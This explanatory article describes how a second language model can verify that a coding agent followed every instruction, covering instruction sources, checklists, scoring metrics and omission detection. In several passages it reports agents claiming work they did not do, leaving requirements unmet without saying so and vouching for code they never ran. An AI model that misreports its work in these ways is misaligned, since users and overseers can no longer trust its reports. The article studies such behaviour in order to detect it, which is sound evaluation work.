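# Using a second language model to check that an agent acted on every instruction

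## What does it mean to act on every instruction?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task over many steps. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool to open a file or run a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it writes a closing message to the user. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. An agent often receives dozens of instructions at once and may skip some without reporting it. A common remedy is to show a second language model the instructions and the agent's work, and ask which instructions the agent did not address. That second model is the verifier, which many papers call an LLM judge.

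Following instructions is different from doing the task well. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the accuracy of an answer from its compliance with rules about format, style or structure, and a model can achieve either without the other. The instruction-following evaluator in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, makes the same distinction. It gives a single yes or no on whether a response satisfies every explicit instruction, and ignores factual accuracy and writing quality. However, under its rules a purely evasive response, with no partial answer, passes by default. A user who wants to know whether the work got done needs a stricter definition, in which doing nothing about an instruction counts as a failure.

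### Where the instructions come from

What the user types is only part of the instruction set, which is everything the agent has to do or avoid. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, a benchmark for coding agents, list six places where instructions sit:

- defaults that the agent's platform inserts
- the system prompt, in which a developer sets the agent's role and general behavior
- descriptions of tools
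- descriptions of skills, which are reusable procedures that the agent loads when it needs them
- project files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md
- the user's current request

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, another benchmark for coding agents, also count memory that persists from earlier sessions.

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Their 21-character test prompt made up less than 0.1% of every agent's latest request. A real user would type more, but the rest of the request ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the system prompt is 13% of the request and the tool definitions are 77%. Those definitions also include a rule that a person would hardly look for there. In 492 of 493 captured releases of Claude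 Code, the description of the command-line tool instructs the model to add a co-author line to its commit messages.

To check an agent against its instructions, you therefore first have to find them. Message labels don't reliably identify them, because Gemini CLI and Qwen Code place some of their own text in messages marked as the user's. A list of instructions also goes out of date quickly. Paixão and colleagues found that the instruction text or a tool changed in 29% of transitions between consecutive releases.

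Instructions from so many authors can also conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction an authority level, and the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. An agent that skips the lower-level instruction for this reason has not made a mistake. Ding and colleagues left conflicts out of their main benchmark so that compliance would be unambiguous, and built a separate set of 32 tasks with one deliberate conflict in each. The example below has no conflicts.

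### An invented example

In the made-up example in the table, a coding agent works on a company's billing software. Its instructions contain eight requirements, meaning parts that can each be checked separately. The agent has to split a long list of invoices into pages ("pagination") at the address where the software provides the invoices (the "endpoint"). The schema is the layout of the database, the changelog is a file that lists changes for other developers, and the vendor folder holds code from outside suppliers.

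| No. | Requirement | Where it stands | What the agent did | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Add pagination to the invoices endpoint | User's message | Added it | Met |
| 2 | Default to 50 items a page | User's message | Set the default to 50 | Met |
| 3 | Leave the database schema alone | User's message | Left it alone | Met |
| 4 | Run the tests before and after | Project file | Ran them only afterwards | Partly met |
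| 5 | Explain any test it removes | Project file | Removed no test | Met (condition never arose) |
| 6 | Update the changelog | Project file | Nothing | Omitted |
| 7 | Reply in under 150 words | System prompt | Replied in 90 words | Met |
| 8 | Never edit the vendor folder | Tool description | Stayed out of it | Met |

The agent then reports that everything is done.

Requirements 4 and 6 are unmet. The agent carried out half of requirement 4, so the record shows one test run, and a reader who sees it may think to ask about the other. Without the missing run, nobody can tell whether a failing test was already failing. Requirement 6 is an omission. The agent did nothing about the changelog, so nothing in its work points to the omission. If the agent had patched a file in the vendor folder, that would have been a violation of requirement 8, and the edit would be visible.

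These labels depend a little on how finely someone divides the list. If requirement 4, which was partly met, is split into a "before" item and an "after" item, it becomes one met item and one omission.

Huang and colleagues sorted 8,440 failures by the type of rule broken. Rules that require an action or set a minimum, which an agent can break only by doing too little, accounted for 77.1% of the failures. Rules that forbid something or set a maximum accounted for 20.8%. Agents failed the first kind only slightly more often when tested on it (23.8% of the time, against 20.8% for the second), but the benchmark tests it over three times as often. If ordinary coding work has a similar mix, most unmet requirements will resemble 4 and 6, and few will resemble breaking the rule about the vendor folder.

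Requirement 5 applies only if the agent removes a test, and the agent removed none. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the prompts of 50 real agents, leaves such untriggered requirements out of the count, as do Ding and colleagues. The running example counts requirement 5 as met, which is simpler but slightly raises the agent's score. Under either convention, a verifier first has to determine whether the requirement was triggered. Here that means checking the edits for a deleted test, because the requirement will look untriggered if the agent deleted one without saying so.

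An agent can also meet a requirement by coincidence, without following it. An agent that had never seen requirement 3 would probably have left the schema alone anyway. To separate the two cases, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with a rule withheld and noted what models did unprompted. All 12 models in their main comparison scored lower on the rules that went against such defaults than on the rules as a whole, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The distinction hardly matters to a user who only wants the schema left alone, but it helps in guessing which requirements an agent will miss, since those are likely to be the ones that ask for something it would not have done by itself.

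An agent that misses even one requirement has not acted on every instruction. The invented agent therefore failed, although it met six of eight requirements, or 75%. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested eight models on tasks with an average of 32.7 checks each. The models passed 80 to 86% of the checks, but passed all of them in only 10 to 28% of tasks. If failures were independent, a model that passes 86% of checks would pass all the checks in a 33-check task less than 1% of the time. The actual rates are higher, so failures probably cluster in some tasks.

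### When the agent says that it is done

The agent's closing message is a claim about its work, and it needs to be checked against the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and edits. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as claiming in the final response to have done work that the transcript shows the agent did not do. This definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent. The study gave 12 models sets of files to review, small enough to fit in each model's context window, and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. It claimed outright to have done a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a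 fifth.

"Everything is done" is an outright false claim, because the record contradicts it on the changelog and the first test run. If the agent had described the pagination work without mentioning the changelog, its message would have contained no false sentence but would still have misled the user.

A claim can also go further than the record without contradicting it. For example, the agent might have added that the endpoint now handles the largest customers, when it had never tested the endpoint on one. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) count both contradicted and unsupported claims as unfaithful, though they note that an unsupported claim may still be true. Of 435 work reports sampled from real sessions between developers and agents, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. They also examined 339 claims that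 agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

Evidence can also become outdated. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes final reports in which agents vouch for code without having run its final version. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. If test results count only for the version tested, the agent meets the "after" half of requirement 4 only if it didn't edit the code after the tests passed.

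### Checks by code and checks by judgment

Code can check some requirements without a second model. A few lines can count the words in the reply (requirement 7) or check whether any edited file is in the vendor folder (requirement 8), and the result is the same each time.

The best-known attempt to measure instruction following this way is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It uses only what they called verifiable instructions, such as word counts, required keywords and output in JSON (a structured data format). Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of these instructions. They left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear, and they distrusted model judges because nobody could guarantee that the judges were correct.

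Code can also misjudge whether a model followed an instruction. "Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" includes an instruction to end an email with a particular postscript. A model may write the postscript in bold, and a plain text comparison then fails to find it because of the asterisks that mark bold type. The paper therefore supplements its strict score with a loose one, which also checks versions of the response without such markers or without the first or last line. The loose score can make the opposite mistake, because an email over its word limit can pass once the program drops a line. On the same responses, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions by the strict score and 85.37% by the loose one.

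Later benchmarks check a wider range of constraints, some with code and some with a language model. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), IFBench (2025) has 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking function. FollowBench (2024) relies on a strong language model as the evaluator. Qi and colleagues use code for some constraints, a model for others, and both for the rest. To check that an abstract has at least 100 words, a model finds the abstract and code counts the words. Requirement 6 suits a different mixture. Code can check whether the changelog file changed, which is enough to catch the omission in the example. But an agent could pass that check by adding a blank line, so a model also needs to read the change and decide whether it describes the new pagination.

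In the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, whose rules resemble those of real software projects, fixed checks in code covered 13.3% of the verdicts, and a model contributed to nearly all the others. Code could check quite a few of the eight invented requirements. But instructions are written in prose and change from task to task, and writing a new program for each one soon takes more work than asking a model.

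Using a model to check instructions sacrifices some reliability. Purpura and colleagues used code to check formatting, vocabulary and sentence rules, and a model to check matters such as tone or unsupported claims. On 250 responses, the model's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

### Scoring a verifier

Scoring a verifier requires knowing the right answer for each requirement, either from a careful human reader or from a test whose author planted the faults. Suppose a verifier flags only that the agent did not run the tests before making the change, and passes the other seven requirements.

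A **miss** is an unmet requirement that the verifier reports as met. There is one, the changelog. A **false alarm** is a met requirement that the verifier reports as unmet. There are none.

The **detection rate** is the share of unmet requirements that the verifier reports as unmet. Here, two requirements are unmet and the verifier caught one, so the rate is 50%. A different verdict on either one would have changed the rate to 0% or 100%, so a detection rate means little without the number of unmet requirements it is based on.

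Plain accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%, a flattering figure that owes most of its height to the six requirements with nothing wrong. **Balanced accuracy** corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on met requirements and the accuracy on unmet ones:

(6/6 + 1/2) / 2 = 75%

A verifier that passed everything without reading it would score 50%.

Two other measures are common in the literature. One is **macro-F1**, which is based on precision and recall. For the class "unmet", precision is the share of flagged requirements that really are unmet (here 1/1), and recall is the detection rate (1/2). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. It comes to 0.67 for "unmet" and 0.92 for "met", where precision is 6/7 and recall is 6/6. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, about 0.79, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one. Yang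 and colleagues score their detector of unfaithful reports this way.

**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The verifier agrees with the right answers on 7 of 8 requirements, or 0.875. It marks 1/8 of the requirements as unmet, while 2/8 are actually unmet, so random verdicts in the verifier's proportions would match the right answers with probability (1/8 × 2/8) + (7/8 × 6/8) = 0.6875. Kappa is then (0.875 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875) = 0.1875 / 0.3125 = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Paixão and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.7 when two people, or a person and a model, labeled the same text.

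Kappa can reveal a weakness that raw agreement misses because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In an early audit by Huang and colleagues, a model judge agreed with a human reference on 69.0% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.515. The judge agreed with a second judge model almost as often, on 62.1% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.163. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 36% for the first comparison and about 55% for the second.

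## How is a second model asked to find unaddressed instructions?

The quickest way to use a verifier is to give it the instructions and the agent's work and ask whether the agent followed everything. A user can also ask it to list whatever the agent did not address. A checklist takes more preparation because someone must first split the instructions into separate requirements, and the verifier then judges whether the agent met each one. The same model can do all three, but the user learns different things from each.

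### One verdict, an open list or a checklist

The evaluator in Strands Agents, for example, gives a single yes-or-no verdict. For the invented billing agent, the correct verdict is no, so the user would learn that something is wrong, but not whether the agent forgot a changelog entry or damaged the database. The evaluator also checks only the most recent turn, and by default it passes any response to a message without explicit instructions. If the user's latest message was "go ahead" and the instructions came earlier, the agent could pass without being checked against them.

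A verifier can work through the requirements and still report a single verdict. One prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) has the model play three experts, one of whom, "the Literalist", lists every specific constraint in the instruction. The model then ends its answer with "sat" if the output satisfies all the constraints and "unsat" otherwise, so software that collects only the last line loses the list.

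An open request, such as "List every instruction that the agent did not address", gives the user a list to act on, but what the verifier leaves out is ambiguous. If it reports only that the agent ran the tests once, the user can't tell whether it checked for a changelog entry and wrongly judged that there was one, or never checked. The verifier also has to find the requirements and judge them in one pass. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench*, a test of judge models, that general models ranked responses better with a checklist. They suspect that picking constraints out of complex instructions is the hard part.

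With a checklist, the changelog has its own line, and the verifier has to give a verdict on it. The clearest advantage for finding skipped instructions is that the checklist leaves a record of what the verifier checked, so the user can compare each verdict with the right answer. However, the verifier gives no verdict on an instruction that is missing from the list. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve evaluation by a model.

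### Building the checklist

The first step is to collect all the instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, which finds failures in agent records using rules drawn from the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's task. Ding and colleagues also cover reminders that the agent's platform inserts, which appear only in the messages the model receives. A user who gives the verifier only the project file and their own request would leave out requirement 8, the ban on editing the vendor folder, because it appears in a tool description.

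The next step is to split the instructions into single requirements. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half positive and half negative, each opening with the customer's number, and then a two-sentence summary. The paper turns this request into eight yes/no questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten customers and whether each review is just one sentence long.

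How finely to split the instructions is a matter of judgment. Wen and colleagues give the extracting model several rules for splitting them. Each item must make sense on its own, each part of the instruction text may appear in only one item, and the model must merge requirements that depend on each other. Background material, worked examples and empty phrases such as "complete the following tasks" do not count as requirements.

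The prompt's writer must also decide whether the list may include requirements that nobody stated. *XIFBench* (2025) instructs its extracting model to derive requirements only from the instruction, without inference, and AgentPex follows the same policy. By contrast, the checklist prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which follows a 2024 template by Cook and colleagues, also allows criteria that are "generally sensible" for the subject. Allowing them may help in judging quality, but it makes false alarms more likely when the goal is to find skipped instructions, because the agent can fail an item that nobody gave it.

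Each requirement also has to keep its condition and scope. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which tests agents on unusual cases, uses the pattern "WHEN X situation, agent MUST/MUST NOT do Y". *TellOnce* (2026) turns a developer's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent. For each rule it checks, it records when the rule applies, at which stage to check it, what evidence the check needs, and what counts as compliance or violation. Requirement 4 in the running example might be recorded as applying to any code change and needing one test run before the first edit and another after the last, so a single run is not enough.

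Code can then check the instructions that don't need a model's judgment. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has a model sort constraints into hard ones, which have clear yes/no criteria that a program can check, and soft ones, which need a model's judgment. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, sorted 713 requirements from 87 agent tasks. Existing tests covered 82.3% of them, someone could write a fixed check for another 14.9%, and only 2.8% needed a model's judgment. Those tasks came from a benchmark with its own official tests, so a model would have to judge a far larger share of a user's ordinary instructions.

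A model can also write the checks. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, had a model write scripts to check instructions in project files such as AGENTS.md, then ran them on coding agents' commits drawn from a collection of 6,541. They accepted a script only if it passed a minimum number of test cases and at least one independently generated script corroborated it. Because the scripts inspect commits, they can check whether an agent changed the changelog, but normally not whether it ran the tests before it started.

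Checks written in code can also be wrong. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited 30 checking programs and found that 10.2% of the 55,962 failures they reported were wrong. In one case, a model wrote five sentences and a block of code, but the program counted eight sentences because it treated full stops inside the code as sentence endings. Ten of the 30 programs made no such errors, so the errors were concentrated in particular kinds of check.

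Some requirements fit neither route. When *TellOnce* cannot validate a reliable check for a clear rule, the agent still receives the rule as guidance, but nothing checks whether the agent follows it. When a rule stays ambiguous, the system leaves it inactive. A verifier's report should list such requirements as unchecked, because a reader will otherwise assume they passed.

For the remaining requirements, the verifier looks for evidence in the trajectory. Qin, Yin and Wang let their judge count only tool outputs and file contents shown in the record, not the agent's claims about its own work. This rule is sensible because closing messages often overstate what an agent did. Wen and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to copy each requirement unchanged, explain its reasoning with details from the response, and only then give a verdict. The judge may not skip or add requirements. It judges each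 one independently but receives the full instructions as context.

### Turning verdicts into a score

A checklist with n requirements produces a vector of n verdicts, j = (j1, j2, ..., jn), in which 1 stands for met and 0 for unmet. With the eight requirements of the running example, and requirement 5 counted as met, the correct vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1). The share of requirements met is the average of the entries:

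r = (j1 + j2 + ... + jn) / n = 6/8 = 75%

Qin, Song and colleagues introduced an early version of this measure for whole sets of instructions, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR). If instruction i has m(i) requirements, and r(i, j) is 1 when the response meets the j-th of them and 0 when it does not, then

DRFR = (sum of all r(i, j)) / (sum of all m(i))

InFoBench has 500 instructions, broken down into 2,250 requirements. Before it, evaluators often gave a response a single score, for instance from 1 to 5. InFoBench instead uses DRFR, the share of requirements that are met. When three experts scored the same responses with both methods, they agreed with each other more under DRFR, especially on the harder instructions.

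DRFR pools the requirements from all instructions, so instructions with many requirements count more than those with few. If one response meets both of its requirements and another meets four of eight, the pooled ratio is 6/10, or 60%, while averaging the two responses' scores gives 75%.

A zero in InFoBench can mean either that the response broke the requirement or that it contains nothing relevant to the requirement. The ratio therefore mixes violations with omissions, and a user who wants to tell them apart has to read the explanations.

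A stricter score counts only responses that satisfy every criterion. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a checklist so that a response is acceptable only if the answer to every question is yes. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both the percentage of responses that satisfy every criterion and the percentage of criteria satisfied across all responses.

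Neither figure shows which requirements failed. An agent that skipped the changelog and the first test run would score 75%, and so would one that skipped the changelog and edited the vendor folder. Wen and colleagues do not rank such responses against each other. They place one response above another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

### How many labels?

Most of these checklists allow only a yes or no verdict. In InFoBench, even a minor deviation counts as a no, so one hotel review with two sentences is enough to fail the item about one-sentence reviews. Wen and colleagues are equally strict, with one written exception: a response may be up to 10% above or below a target length. An explicit tolerance is better than leaving each verdict to the verifier's discretion, but it should not extend to limits, so a reply of 160 words still breaks a rule to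 stay under 150.

With only two labels, the verifier can't record how badly a response failed a requirement. When Wen and colleagues checked their rankings by hand, they removed pairs in which both responses broke a requirement but one broke it less badly. A "partly met" label would record the difference, but the verifier could use it to avoid choosing between yes and no, and someone would have to decide how much credit it earns. For requirement 4, it is cleaner to split the item into two yes-or-no items. "Partly met" is more useful when the parts are hard to list in advance, as with a changelog entry that describes only some of the changes.

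In Qin, Yin and Wang's method, a judge labels each checklist item yes, no or abstain. It abstains when the record does not contain enough evidence to decide, and the score excludes those items. They separately report how much of the checklist the judge decided. This keeps an agent from losing points for something the record doesn't show. But a skipped instruction may also leave no trace in the record, so a verifier that finds nothing about the changelog may abstain, and the skipped requirement then drops out of the score.

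The solution is to decide beforehand how the second model should interpret a missing action. If the record is complete and the instruction was to do something, the lack of a matching action is evidence that the agent didn't do it. If the instruction was to avoid something, it means the agent complied. It makes sense for the second model to abstain when the record is cut off or the action could have happened outside it.

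A "not applicable" label is for requirements whose condition never arose, such as the one about removed tests. Like an abstention, it removes an item from the count, so a verifier that overuses it can hide failures. The table shows how the choice of labels changes the score for the same work.

| Labels | Requirement 4: one of two test runs | Requirement 5: no test removed | Requirement 6: no changelog entry | Share met |
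| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met, unmet | Unmet | Met | Unmet | 6/8 = 75% |
| Met, unmet, abstain | Unmet | Met | Abstain, if the verifier treats silence as missing evidence | 6/7 = 86% |
| Met, partly met, not met, not applicable | Partly met | Not applicable | Not met | 5/7 = 71%, or 5.5/7 = 79% with half credit |

### A prompt and the report it should produce

The following prompt combines these steps. It assumes that code has already checked requirements 7 and 8 and that the input includes the results.

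The second model is given the agent's full instructions, a numbered checklist of the requirements in them, the results of any checks by code, and the complete record of the agent's work in numbered steps. It is asked to say first if the record looks incomplete, and to go through every checklist item in order. If a requirement has a condition that never arose, the model answers NOT APPLICABLE and states what it checked. Otherwise, it looks for evidence in tool calls, tool results, edits and code checks, and does not count the agent's statements that it did something. It quotes the evidence with the step number, or writes "none found" and states where it looked, and then answers MET, PARTLY MET or NOT MET. A required action is NOT MET if the model finds no sign of it, and a prohibition is MET if the model finds no violation. The model then lists every requirement that is PARTLY MET or NOT MET,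 with what is missing. Finally, it rereads the full instructions and lists any requirement that the checklist leaves out.

Suppose the agent's record has nine steps. It reads code in steps 1 to 4, edits the invoices endpoint in steps 5 and 6, adds a test in step 7, runs the tests in step 8 and writes its closing message in step 9. A good verifier would return something like this:

| No. | Verdict | Evidence |
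| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MET | Step 5 adds `page` and `page_size` to the endpoint |
| 2 | MET | Step 6: `page_size = 50` |
| 3 | MET | Steps 5 to 7 change only `invoices.py` and `test_invoices.py`; no command alters the database |
| 4 | PARTLY MET | Step 8: "42 passed", after the last edit. No test run before step 5 |
| 5 | NOT APPLICABLE | The edits in steps 5 to 7 delete no test |
| 6 | NOT MET | None found. Searched every edit and command for the changelog |
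| 7 | MET | Code check: 90 words |
| 8 | MET | Code check: no edited file is in the vendor folder |

> **Unmet:** 4 (no test run before the change) and 6 (no changelog entry).
>
> **Requirements missing from the checklist:** none.

The evidence column lets a person check the verifier quickly. If the verifier had passed requirement 6 and cited step 7, a person could look at that step and see a new test but no changelog. An omission leaves nothing to quote, so the verifier lists where it searched, and the user can repeat the search.

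The last instruction in the prompt adds a small open request to the checklist. It has the weaknesses of any open request, and an answer of "none" is weak evidence that the checklist is complete. But it adds little work, and it is the only part of this prompt that can catch a requirement someone missed when writing the checklist.

### How the checklist itself goes wrong

Wen and colleagues had people correct the checklists in their benchmark, many of which a model had drafted. Their guidelines list five faults to look for: vague items, omissions, expired requirements, invented requirements and inaccurate paraphrases.

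An omission from the checklist is the worst of these errors when looking for skipped instructions. If the changelog item is lost in the split, the verifier judges the other seven correctly and reports only the missing test run, so the user sees no sign that an item was left out. An invented requirement tends to produce a false alarm, which the user can investigate.

The extraction prompt can itself cause omissions. The template in *EDGEGEN* specifies an exact number of criteria and gives priority to rules that matter across many test cases. This suits its purpose of selecting criteria for testing an agent. But when a checklist has to cover everything, a number set too low forces the model to drop requirements, and a preference for broad rules makes it more likely to omit one-off requests, such as a default of 50 items a page.

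Merging several requirements into one checklist item also loses information. *XIFBench* notes that GPT-4o sometimes writes constraints that contain several requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains models with checklists, gives the example of an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A poor checklist item covers both Paris and the three bullet points. If the running example had an item "run the tests and update the changelog", the correct verdict would be "unmet", but that single verdict would cover two problems. A lenient verifier might even pass the item because the agent did run the tests.

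Dropping a condition from an instruction usually leads to a false alarm. If "Explain any test you remove" becomes "Explain the removed tests", a verifier that finds no explanation may fail an agent that removed nothing. A condition may also appear far from its rule, so *AgenTest* (2026), which extracts business rules to test agents, gives its model the complete system prompt rather than one passage at a time. *TellOnce* tests each check before using it. A model writes examples in which the agent complies, violates the rule, or never triggers it, and a separate call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The check is used only if the labels agree and it gives the expected result on every example.

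Instructions can also stop applying during the work. Suppose the user had written, halfway through, "Make it 100 items a page". A checklist that still required 50 would fail an agent that followed the change and pass one that ignored it. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark with checklists written by human experts, avoids this problem because its criteria cover only the instructions that apply to the final turn.

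But the later instruction does not always take precedence, because a system prompt can outrank a user's message. Wen and colleagues had 16 judge models compare pairs of responses to instructions in which the system prompt and the user's message often conflict, without giving the judges a checklist. Fourteen did worse than random guessing, usually because they preferred the response that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. So it is safer to settle conflicts when writing the checklist than to leave them to the verifier.

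Inaccurate paraphrases may be more common than outright omissions. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) provides weak evidence for this. When models translated planning problems into code for a solver, wrongly defined constraints accounted for 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors, and missing constraints were much rarer. The proportion may differ for a checklist in plain English, where the model can copy the original words.

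Qin, Yin and Wang require every item to include a verbatim quotation from the task, and a program confirms that the quotation is there. All 713 of their items passed. This check catches invented items, and the quotations let a reader compare each item with its source. The check cannot catch omissions, because the program starts from the items on the list and never looks for text without an item. A checklist for finding skipped instructions therefore also needs a check that starts from the text, like the one in *AgenTest*. After a first extraction, *AgenTest* divides the system prompt into passages, checks whether the list covers each one, and adds an item when a passage expresses a missing rule.

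### How complete are model-written checklists?

In the largest comparison, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote checklists for 1,147 cases. Five automatic methods recovered only 26.3% to 53.8% of the experts' items, depending on the method. Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the items the methods produced matched nothing on the experts' lists. The method with the best recovery rate starts from general criteria that people wrote.

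These figures probably understate how well a model can copy out explicit instructions. The experts also listed requirements that nobody had stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people, and only 8.8% of the cases are specifically about following instructions. The matching was also strict. Two items matched only if a model judged that they would pass and fail essentially the same responses, so an item that merged two of the experts' requirements could match neither. On a sample of 200, the model's judgments agreed with a human's 79% of the time.

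The poor checklists made the verdicts less accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked seven judge models to choose the better of two responses, and the models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the experts' checklists than with their own. On 100 cases, human judges chose correctly 92% of the time with the experts' checklists and 61% with Gemini's, so the problem was the checklists themselves. Generating more criteria did not help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four samples and 46.8% with 32.

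*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tested newer checklist writers on two parts of the same benchmark. Its system, ReVeR, reached an F1 of 46.3 on the 123 instruction-following prompts and 32.1 on 419 chat prompts, against 34.9 and 23.6 for the closer of two competitors. Explicit instructions therefore seem easier to list. Most of ReVeR's gain came from writing fewer items that were not on the experts' lists. In the share of the experts' items recovered, which is what matters for finding omissions, ReVeR beat the better competitor by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

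The length of a checklist is a poor guide to its coverage. In *ExpertLongBench* (2025), experts' checklists for a legal, a health and a chemistry task had 26, 29 and 6 items, while model-written ones had 20, 22 and 7. The totals are fairly close, but the model-written lists contained subjective and unsuitable items. One item was whether a legal expert or peer had reviewed the summary, which a reader can't tell from the summary itself. To judge coverage, someone has to compare the list with a reference. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) does this for web agents by having a grading model compare each new checklist with a reference one and rate, among other things, whether it includes all the key steps.

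A model can write better checklist items if it sees some finished work. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* found that checklists written with sample responses were more objective and better separated, while those written from the instruction alone stayed closer to it. The agent's own work is a risky sample for finding omissions, because a model that has just read it may list what the agent did and overlook what it skipped. Qin, Yin and Wang avoid this by finalizing the checklist before any model sees a trajectory. Ding and colleagues use trajectories, but from a reference agent outside the group they test. GPT-5.1 proposes checks from several of these trajectories and merges the lists, and people then review the result.

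Nearly all of these measurements come from short prompts. Most of the experts' lists in RubricBench have four to six items, and most of the generated lists in *Soft-SVeRL* have five to eight. The coding tasks of Ding and colleagues involve far more checks, based on instructions from many sources. A model could well do better than the RubricBench figures when the rules are plainly worded, and worse when there are many of them. For an instruction set as large as those in the coding tasks, a user should compare the checklist with the source text passage by passage before relying on any verdict.

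## Is a missing item harder to notice than a wrong one?

An edit to the vendor folder would appear in the invented billing agent's record, but the skipped changelog entry does not. A verifier that checks only whether each of the agent's nine steps is acceptable could approve all nine and miss the omission. To catch it, the verifier has to go back to the changelog instruction and look for an edit that carries it out.

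*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) makes a formal version of this argument about answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used to grade a test. The reviewer in the argument always knows whether a given answer is correct. Such a reviewer can find a wrong entry by checking the answers on the key, but has to think of a missing answer before checking it.

Let K be the drafted key, and let A and B be two sets of answers, either of which might be the correct one. They agree on the entries in K but differ on what K leaves out:

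A ∩ K = B ∩ K, but A \ K ≠ B \ K

Here A ∩ K means the answers that are in both A and K, and A \ K means the answers in A that are not in K. The reviewer gets the same replies whether A or B is the correct set, unless it asks about an answer that is in only one of them. It therefore can't be sure that K is complete unless it asks about every possible answer outside K or learns from another source how many correct answers there are. With that number, it could tell that answers are missing, but not which ones.

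The argument applies to human reviewers too. It also implies that a reviewer who only strikes out wrong entries never makes a key more complete, however many times they review it.

A verifier that checks an agent is better placed than this reviewer because it has the instructions, which state what should be there. The argument that missing items are harder to notice applies fully only if the verifier starts from the agent's work and never goes back to the instructions. Experiments are needed to show whether models do go back to them.

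An early attempt to have models find omissions came from research on summaries of conversations. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) give the example of two people discussing a depressed friend. A model's summary mentions that one of them will call another friend for advice, but leaves out that both are worried and that the friend they plan to call is a psychologist. The summary reads well, so a reader would have to compare it with the conversation to notice the gaps.

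Zou and colleagues defined a task in which a model is given a conversation and its summary and has to pick out the utterances whose content the summary omits. They identified omissions by comparing each summary with a reference summary from an existing dataset. Even with pretrained models, at least 70% of the summaries left out something in the reference. The omitted content was scattered throughout the conversations, so a checker could not save time by concentrating on one part.

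### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked it to list the missing lines. This makes the comparison about as easy as it can be. The benchmark contains 4,302 such tasks, which use poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where developers share code. An average task is only about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

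The table shows F1 scores for some of the 14 models, so both missed lines and wrongly listed lines count against a model. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which a marker reading "missing line" replaced each removed line.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average | Average with gaps marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
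| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
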